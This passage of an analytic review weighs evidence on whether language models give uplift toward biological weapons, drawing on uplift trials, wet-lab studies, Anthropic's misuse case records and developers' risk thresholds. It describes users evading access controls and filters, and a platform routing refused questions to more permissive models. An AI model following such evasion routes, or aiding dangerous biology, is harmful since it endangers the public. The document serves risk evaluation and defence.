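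Long answers are a particular problem when graders award marks for each step included, because a model can list steps that its user doesn't understand. Changing the list of graded steps can also change the result, and Anthropic restated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift as 1.53 after Deloitte updated its rubric. The counts of critical failures are more convincing than the scores, because writing more does not remove a fatal mistake. Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice results are not affected by answer length.

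### What remains of the findings of 2023 and 2024

For work on a screen, these trials refute the general claim that a language model can add nothing to a search engine. Each trial has serious flaws, but the flaws differ. Anthropic tested people on open-ended plans, while Zhang and colleagues used questions with fixed answers and had no model of their own to sell, so neither long-winded answers nor a developer's interests would explain both results.

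RAND's and OpenAI's results may still have been correct for the models of 2023. In OpenAI's trial, experts with an unrestricted GPT-4 gained 0.88 points on a 10-point accuracy scale, or about 9% of the scale. In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Opus 4 gained 38% of the scale. The tasks and grading differed too much for an exact comparison, but a trial with 25 people in each group could easily miss a 9% gain and would be very unlikely to miss a 38% gain.

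RAND's result could also reflect the refusals its teams met. Anthropic tested much better models and also removed the refusals, so its trial alone cannot separate the effects of these two changes. Anthropic's figures for successive models, from 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.53 for Opus 4, suggest that better models explain at least part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' participants also benefited from models with ordinary safeguards, though only on questions, not on attack plans.

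In 2023 RAND's graders found no workable plan, and nothing in Anthropic's later trials clearly contradicts that finding. Participants in Anthropic's trials still made critical mistakes, including those with doctorates who used Mythos Preview. The trials also did not test the sceptics' argument about practical skill, because nobody had to make anything work. Anthropic called written plans a much weaker guide to danger than real-world performance. The experts it surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but some thought others might be overstating it as a barrier. Anthropic was funding longer studies of laboratory skill to find out whether they were.

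## Laboratory trials with novices

Testing the sceptics' argument about practical skill requires a wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work, in this case with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. Such trials are rare. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest in 2025. It found no significant difference between novices with language models and novices with only the internet, and researchers still disagree about why.

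### Small pilots

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial. It could cite only a few earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, and these were short or had no more than ten participants.

One of these pilots took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. Their task was a common three-day procedure that ends with bacteria making a harmless protein.

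Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would put its users at least this far ahead about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with the model had finished. The paper gives the internet-only total as three, but its account of the attempts adds up to two.

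Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so some of the successes in the internet-only group were partly due to that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that this makes their results a poor measure of how hard the task is.

The pilot was more useful for observing how participants used the models. Early sessions used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and watch video, but its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The o1 model did not have this problem, but participants said its answers were so long that reading them slowed their work.

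Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs should record in detail where people succeed and fail, and should not aim for statistical significance. That is sensible advice for a study of ten people, but a developer deciding on safeguards also needs to know how large the effect is. The researchers also recommended a task that almost nobody can finish without a model, so that any help from the model would be visible. The Active Site trial later showed that when a task is so hard that hardly anyone in either group finishes it, a study can detect only a very large effect.

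The UK AI Security Institute has also run laboratory studies but has published very little about them. Its December 2025 report states that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, and that those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The report gives no numbers and mentions no comparison group for this work. It does give numbers for a written task, in which the odds of producing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with models as for people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

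### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

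Participants with model access could switch freely among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so this trial is much less open to the doubt about RAND's 2023 trial, in which teams went back to their search engines when models refused to answer.

Network filters blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet-only group. In the exit survey, four of the 76 participants admitted to using AI tools occasionally, and excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

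Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received only safety training, and each task came with a goal but no instructions for reaching it. They chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked but could not message anyone for help.

The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began and the analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. However, they lowered the standard for success on one task after the trial ended, because the supplies they had provided made the original standard too strict. They still did not know the groups at that point, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour one.

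The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial. The forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

### Nine people out of 153

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three, as did five of the 76 without. The trial also included a warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rate for each task.

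| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Hong and colleagues reported the uplift on this outcome as a risk ratio of 0.79 (5.2% ÷ 6.6%), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true success rate for novices with only the internet, the interval implies a rate between 1.6% and 17% for novices with models. The result is therefore compatible with models considerably reducing a novice's chance of success and with models more than doubling it. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

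The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The 77 forecasters and specialists surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, also expected a large gain. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

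The nine people who finished the core tasks were probably unusually capable. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt the virus task. If success at cloning and the virus task had been unrelated, only 2% or 3% of participants would have completed both, but about 6% did. Differences between people seem to have mattered more for finishing than access to a model, much as RAND found with its planning teams.

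Cell culture was the only task where models may have made a clear difference. The 14-point difference just missed statistical significance when Hong and colleagues included all participants (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. These results call for some caution because they are the most favourable of many comparisons, and the tests of success rates could detect only an improvement.

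### Further along, but not finished

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that combined the evidence from all five tasks. They used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with starting assumptions to give a probability for each possible size of effect. The model used the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and accounted for differences in ability between participants.

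For a hypothetical "typical" task of this kind, the statistical model estimated that novices with language models would succeed 1.42 times as often as novices without them. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% chance that language models helped at all. The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome only by coincidence.

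The estimate of 1.42 is for a single task. The pooled estimate for all three core tasks was lower, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Even a ratio of 2.35 would have raised the internet-only success rate from 6.6% to about 15%, so most novices would still have failed. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models. It is weaker evidence about laboratory work in general, because the trial covered only five tasks in one laboratory.

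People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and found that the model group had a higher completion rate at every step except the last step of cloning. (Active Site's summary uses a different count, 16 steps out of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a group that gets ahead at the start tends to stay ahead. In a separate analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the estimated chance that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

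Hong and colleagues argue that partial progress matters because people who get further are more likely to finish eventually, and a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks. But someone who reaches the last step with the wrong materials is not close to finishing. Many of the people with models were in that position in the cloning task, where their group led until the end and then fell slightly behind.

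### Skill, bad advice or poor use

The same models did very well on the benchmarks that Hong and colleagues had used to choose them. One explanation for the weak laboratory results is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, which is difficult to put into words. A model can describe a technique but cannot watch a novice's hands. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and video can show what a healthy sample looks like or how fast to move.

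The results for individual tasks do not fit well with the idea that tacit knowledge was the main reason models failed to help. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard for novices because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet-only group taught themselves to do it, and it was also the task where models seemed to help most. Models helped least with cloning, even though it begins with choices that people make at a computer.

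The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. As a result, people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

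A third possibility is that participants used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment can be more useful than a beginner's description. Novices may also not know what to ask next, a problem Esvelt found even with trained biologists. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

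Studies disagree on whether novices who use models more do better. In the Active Site trial, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the UK AI Security Institute found that heavier users did better. Neither finding shows whether using models more would improve a person's results. Struggling participants may ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit. Keen participants may also ask more questions, but they may work harder too, which would make model use look helpful even if it weren't. A trial could test this by randomly assigning some people to much longer training in how to use the models.

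### Rereading the participants' notebooks

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that strengthened the case for wrong advice as an explanation. They reviewed the chat logs and laboratory notebooks of participants who had access to models, concentrating on cloning because it includes a stage where people choose materials and a method before doing anything by hand.

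Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so it looked as if most people had known what to do but couldn't do it. But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of them right, and the notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues reclassified everyone according to what they used in their last attempt.

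| Outcome on the cloning task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials but the wrong method | 4 |
| Made choices that could have worked, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore estimate that the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, about twice the 21% that the original classification implied.

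The reanalysis indicates that lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Of the 65 people who did not succeed, 31 had chosen materials or a method that could not have worked however skilled they were. But 17 of the 29 people who chose well still failed, so practical difficulty remained a substantial barrier. The 41% success rate among those who chose well may be too high for novices in general. People who made the right choices were probably more capable or careful than the others, and some of those who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway.

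If everyone who requested materials had chosen well and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of those who had only the internet. This is a generous estimate of what better advice could have achieved on one task, but it shows that a trial with better models could produce a quite different result.

These counts cover only the participants with models, so they do not explain the difference between the two groups. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, so the internet-only participants may have chosen badly about as often. In that case, the choices were difficult and the models did not make them easier. SecureBio also has some stake in the question because it helped create the VCT, and the trial seemed to cast doubt on the high scores on that test. However,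 its counts come from the trial's records, and a participant with the wrong materials could not have succeeded, whatever SecureBio's motives.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle badly written questions better. Torres had similarly told the Hindustan Times in May 2026 that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences.

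This finding cannot replace a new trial because it is evidence about the models' advice, not about what people can do with it. No new novices went into a laboratory, and there was no new internet-only group. The researchers also knew from the first trial which mistakes to look for. A novice who gets past those mistakes may make others at later steps, which novices in 2025 reached too rarely for such mistakes to be recorded. The finding supports a prediction that a new trial would show more uplift, but that prediction could still be wrong.

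### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

A week earlier, in October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak, also scientists at SecureBio, had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the idea of such a barrier is too vague to rely on. They write that people use the term for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that no one has described before, and they arrange these skills by how long each takes to learn.

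| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing new kinds of failure | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement, at the bottom of the table, is a real barrier for novices, but they claim that the simplest route to causing harm does not require it. If they are right, a determined person could acquire the skills a novice lacks in a few weeks or months, and inexperience would not reliably stop an attacker. Brent and McKelvey made a related argument for RAND in 2025.

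Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are within reach, citing the roughly 131,500 degrees that American universities awarded in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, some still at school, also enter an international competition to engineer living things. Many people can clearly learn laboratory skills, but most of these students had teachers, equipment and classmates, so the figures are poor evidence about someone working alone and in secret.

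The Active Site trial is a better test because its participants had no teacher, and its results partly support both sides. In eight weeks, more than half of the participants who had only the internet learned cell culture, and more than three-quarters passed the warm-up task. That is close to what Jia and colleagues would predict for manual techniques. But only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks, even though Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials.

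A real project would be harder in several respects. Participants did not have to obtain anything or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that any participant could have completed such a project alone. The virus was also simpler to make than some that cause disease. But an attacker could take far longer than 156 hours and might be more persistent than a student paid by the hour. Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, thinks the success of even a few novices should not be dismissed, according to the Hindustan Times.

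The opposing view is that the later rows of the table cannot be avoided. Second Thoughts argues that no amount of reading replaces a mentor, and Ouagrham-Gormley told the Hindustan Times that anyone who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. The novices who used the wrong materials illustrate this last point. It applies less to advice that a person can test by trying it, and it will matter less if models make fewer mistakes.

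Jia and colleagues are right to separate skills that take weeks from skills that take years. Their stronger claim, that the easy skills are enough for a dangerous outcome, matters more for security, but the public evidence does not settle it. In their own table, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and someone working in an improvised laboratory would presumably have to adapt a good deal. It would be unwise to rely on inexperience as the main defence, but the trial suggests that it still stopped most people in mid-2025.

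### Cost, timing and the trials still missing

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. One of its authors compares this with about $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, in an account published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The trial cost roughly $12,000 per participant, but most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model would be cheap. The author thinks the real shortage is of people who can organise such studies. This one took a team of four more than a year.

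The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, during which four new leading models came out. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running large trials about every six months, alongside companies' quicker pre-release tests, to check whether benchmark scores still correspond to results in real laboratory work.

This plan depends on a developer being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a trial shows that the model is more dangerous than expected. The account acknowledges that the plan does not work for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models. It also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters can take months to develop.

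Even with a regular programme of trials, precision would be a problem. A trial the size of Active Site's would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 15 percentage points, the account's example of a result that would change the overall assessment. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same reliability would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. Researchers could instead use somewhat easier tasks, but they would learn less about the hard ones.

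No published laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later that year, according to the Hindustan Times. The July 2026 study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* was much larger, with 527 teams of non-experts, but it graded plans rather than laboratory work.

No one seems to have run a laboratory trial with trained biologists. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees might be more likely to get uplift. Torres said the field still lacks good data on whether models most help laboratory experts or people who are especially good at using AI.

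Trials with experts would be harder to run because qualified people are difficult to recruit and success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure. No trial can measure the most important outcome, whether a model helps someone make a real biological weapon, because making even part of one would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

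## Records of people seeking weapons help from deployed models

AI companies' records of real conversations can sometimes show whether people want a model's help with a weapon. Trials cannot show this because they recruit volunteers and tell them what to attempt. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which includes five cases of working scientists using Claude for potentially dangerous biology. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. As of mid-October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly attributed a biological attack to help from AI.

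### Five cases from Anthropic's records

The report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons development.

| Project | What Claude did | What Anthropic's safety filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Edited research documents, after the first requests failed | Blocked the first requests |
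| Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how a family of poxviruses evades immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Cataloguing animal venoms and optimising toxins by computer | Helped develop the catalogue and the software | Mostly did not block it |
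| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

Anthropic gives the most detail about how it noticed the first project. In May 2026 its filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though the filter had blocked every exchange. It found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

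Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to governments and the other AI companies affected. The platform's operator returned within days. The research also continued, and Claude later helped edit documents from it, which convinced Anthropic that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help and much less uplift than a stronger model would have. That judgement is plausible, but Anthropic could not observe what the researcher would have done without Claude.

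Anthropic draws a bolder conclusion from the same case, presenting it as evidence of active laboratory programmes that are developing the skills and materials to make more dangerous viruses. It describes the project as a plan in its very early phases, and infers from the labels on the researcher's data that the group probably had physical samples of the virus. This is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may be true.

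The filter let most of the toxin work through by design. Anthropic built it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that have catastrophic potential, not to screen research on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic said it banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from countries it does not serve, so the bans do not mean it found that either was working on a weapon.

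### Why the records rarely reveal intent

All five projects had a possible peaceful purpose. Knowing which changes help bird flu infect mammals could give early warning of a natural pandemic, and the venom project's stated aim was to develop painkillers and antidepressants. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus or toxin more dangerous.

Scientists in a weapons programme may not know the real purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A complete record of such a researcher's conversations with a model would contain honest questions, even though the researcher was working for a weapons programme.

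The warning signs in Anthropic's report are also ambiguous. The scientists hid their locations, but a scientist in a country without access to Claude would have to do that to use it even for studying crop diseases. One of the toxin researchers asked Claude to be vague about the identity of certain proteins in progress reports, which could be concealment or ordinary caution about unpublished results.

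Anthropic also seems to interpret similar wording in different ways. The filter allowed the poxvirus application partly because it focused on weakening the virus. Yet Anthropic's grounds for concern about the mosquito-borne virus project included the emphasis on loss of function in its documents. Anthropic may have been right both times, since it knew more about the second project, including its military connection. But anyone who assumes that sophisticated actors disguise their work can interpret an innocent description as a disguise, and then no description could clear a scientist of suspicion.

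Dangerous projects are probably rare, so false alarms are a serious problem. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 biology projects are preparations for harm, and a company's checks catch nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The company would flag about 109 projects, of which only about 8% would be dangerous. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and similarly found that most of the roughly 35 research efforts it identified were ordinary civilian science.

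The records of conventional weapons work are much easier to interpret. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The filters blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. The group's purpose was clear, and its work had reached a physical test, which Anthropic did not report for any of the biology cases. The group already had expertise and hardware, and a model can write software directly. Anthropic has no evidence, however, that the group fielded a working weapon.

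### How others described the cases

Some accounts of the biology cases made stronger claims than the report did. Volz called them "potential plots" in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, an article for The New York Times. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, told him they were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic had not established that anyone was developing a weapon. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said of the project at the military institute: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

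CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* made a different mistake. It reported Anthropic as saying that the cases are evidence of what the models can do but cannot show that anyone would use them to develop weapons. Anthropic had written this about its controlled tests, and offered the cases as the real-world evidence that those tests lack.

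Anthropic's conclusion is narrower than either account. It took the cases as evidence of research with possible military uses by people who are linked to worrying states and routinely get round its access controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Its evidence is stronger for the evasion of access controls than for the possible military uses. Outsiders cannot check either claim, because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries to protect people who may be innocent. The report also supports policies that Anthropic favours, such as keeping records of use and reserving the strongest biology capabilities for verified users.

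### The alleged plot in India

The clearest allegation of intent to kill comes from India. In November 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men, and accused them of planning a mass poisoning with ricin, a plant toxin. According to The Federal's *Ricin terror plot*, the police said the doctor had obtained equipment and begun preparing the poison, but they were still trying to find out whether he had made any.

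India's National Investigation Agency took over the case in January 2026 and later charged all three men. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports the agency's claim that handlers linked to Islamic State directed the men from abroad and that the doctor turned his home into a secret laboratory. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes that no court has yet tested these allegations.

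The Romanian news site Digi24, relaying an article in The Guardian, reported that the doctor and others allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to find out how to make ricin. It was unclear whether the answers contributed to the alleged attempt.

To settle that, investigators would need to show what the suspects asked the tools, what answers they received, and whether those answers changed what they did. They would also need to rule out other sources of the same help, since the main suspect had a medical degree and allegedly took instructions from handlers. A conviction would not settle the question, because a court could find all three men guilty of conspiracy without deciding whether a chatbot had helped them.

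The case is still relevant to the risk from language models because it suggests that people accused of planning mass murder may turn to a chatbot as readily as anyone else. But it provides little evidence about pandemic risk, because ricin does not spread from person to person. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, considers the plot evidence both that toxins have lasting appeal and that they are difficult to make into a working weapon.

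### The MI5 warning and the press investigations

On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said the misuse of AI that worried him most was its potential to "change the stakes" on existing or new biological weapons. He prefaced the warning with "Not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He feared that unsophisticated attackers might gain dangerous knowledge if companies' safeguards failed, and that AI might generate new pathogens.

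On other forms of attack, McCallum said MI5 had already caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods, but he gave no details that outsiders could check. A year earlier he had said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI to research weapons, while cautioning against scaremongering, according to Antena 3's *Șeful MI5 avertizează*. His statement about biological weapons was instead a forecast, made by someone with access to secret intelligence. It is also evidence that MI5 knew of no successful case, or at least none it would disclose.

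MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, whose reports are meant to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

The most prominent press investigation relied on tests by experts, not on records of attackers. In April 2026 The New York Times described chatbot transcripts that scientists had shared with it, in an article The Star reprinted as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). An AI company had hired one of the scientists, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, to test a model before release, and he was shocked when it gave him a detailed plan for a mass killing.

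The transcripts are good evidence that some models gave alarming answers to people who knew what to ask, but like the red-teaming of 2023, they do not show uplift. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* quotes a virologist, Gustavo Palacios, who compared viruses to complex machines and doubted that an amateur could take apart a Swiss watch and reassemble it. But he and others thought AI could be far more dangerous in the hands of people with technical expertise.

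Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the 2014 work on tacit knowledge, similarly told The Guardian, according to Digi24, that for organisations with laboratories and scientists, AI amplifies existing expertise without removing the need for it. Anthropic's cases fit this concern better than they fit fears about amateurs, because every user was a trained scientist.

Expert opinion is weaker evidence about attacks than a record of someone attempting one. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts. In the survey, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The figure combines experts who see a present danger with those who expect one.

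Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, has independently started a biological weapons project or released a pathogen. This doesn't rule out that a person has done either with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's role might not be public, because investigators may not have found the conversations or may be keeping them secret.

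### What usage logs can and cannot establish

User logs are the best available evidence of demand for weapons help. They can show what people wanted help with, which models they used and whether they came back after a refusal. Occasionally a user's intent is also clear, because they state a purpose or share documents that show it. Before Anthropic's report, there was no comparable public information about how scientists with possible military connections were using a leading model.

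The number of cases in a company's logs does not show how common misuse is. A company that finds 20 suspicious projects in a year has missed another 20 if its checks catch half of all such projects, and another 980 if they catch one in 50. An increase from 20 cases to 40 the next year could mean that misuse had doubled or that the checks had improved. Anthropic chose its five cases as notable examples, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate.

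The people who most want to avoid attention may also leave no record. A developer cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Some services that offer Claude keep no record of conversations, and the platform in the mosquito-borne virus case used one of them. The platform's operator also began sending more permissive models the questions that Claude would refuse. Each company therefore sees only part of a project, and stricter safeguards at one company may move the most worrying requests out of its logs without stopping the work.

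Logs also cannot show whether a person would have succeeded without the model, because they include no comparison group of people who did not use it. The poxvirus application took about an hour with Claude, which probably saved a lot of time. But the applicant described having access to a high-containment laboratory and might have written a similar proposal alone in a few weeks.

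## How developers' risk ratings and forecasters' estimates changed

Developers have to judge how dangerous a model is before release, without usage records or time for a long laboratory trial. Since 2023, the leading companies have rated each model against thresholds they wrote in advance. Their ratings for biological risk rose between 2023 and 2026, even though the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices. Many forecasters who learned that trial's result lowered their risk estimates.

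### How a capability threshold works

Developers use capability thresholds to make "if-then" commitments, a term explained in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a post about the policy's third version. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Setting the threshold and the safeguards before testing the model should make it harder for the company to relax its standards when a release is at stake.

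Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant an event that kills thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks.

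Anthropic also allowed for lowering a model's rating from ASL-3 back to ASL-2 if defences improved or the dangerous information became more widely available.

Models can become more capable between tests, so the policy included a margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed some of its tests to establish this margin, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests also lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best answers, such as asking it to reason step by step, and one round finished three days late. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but leaving out those techniques can make a model look less capable than it is.

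The 2023 policy also committed Anthropic to pausing training or delaying releases if its safeguards fell behind its models. By April 2026, the company said it remained free to pause "even if not required" by the policy.

OpenAI published a safety framework in December 2023 with four risk levels, from Low to Critical, and Google DeepMind published one in 2024. Anthropic reviewed leading developers' published safety frameworks and found that by July 2025 all of them mentioned biological risk.

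### The ratings from 2023 to 2026

The companies' scales are not equivalent, but their biological ratings all moved in the same direction.

| Date | Model | Rating for biology |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Claude 2 | ASL-2 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | Medium |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High, as a precaution |
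| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early-warning level for Google's first CBRN threshold |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Known-weapons threshold (CB-1) probably crossed |
| June to November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Novel-weapons threshold (CB-2) not crossed |

Anthropic rated Claude 2 at ASL-2 because the model sometimes gave information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the risk much. The company saw a real risk that the next generation would reach ASL-3, but all of its models were still at ASL-2 in October 2024, according to its announcement *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

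OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats in August 2024 and o1-preview Medium a month later. In the o1-preview system card, it wrote that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but could not enable non-experts to create one, because they would still need hands-on laboratory skills. OpenAI therefore justified a rating below High by the need for tacit knowledge, which the sceptics also cite as a barrier.

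Ten months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out long tasks on a computer, as High. It acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 in May, and Google also strengthened its precautions. According to the Hindustan Times, all three companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

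### From "we found no uplift" to "we cannot rule it out"

When RAND and OpenAI reported their planning trials in January 2024, readers wanted to know whether there was evidence of uplift. By 2025 developers were asking whether they had enough evidence to rule it out, which shifted the burden of proof. A company that says it cannot rule out uplift is not claiming that anyone has demonstrated it.

The Active Site trial found no significant uplift, but it could not rule out that models double a novice's chance of success. A company could accurately use either result as its headline.

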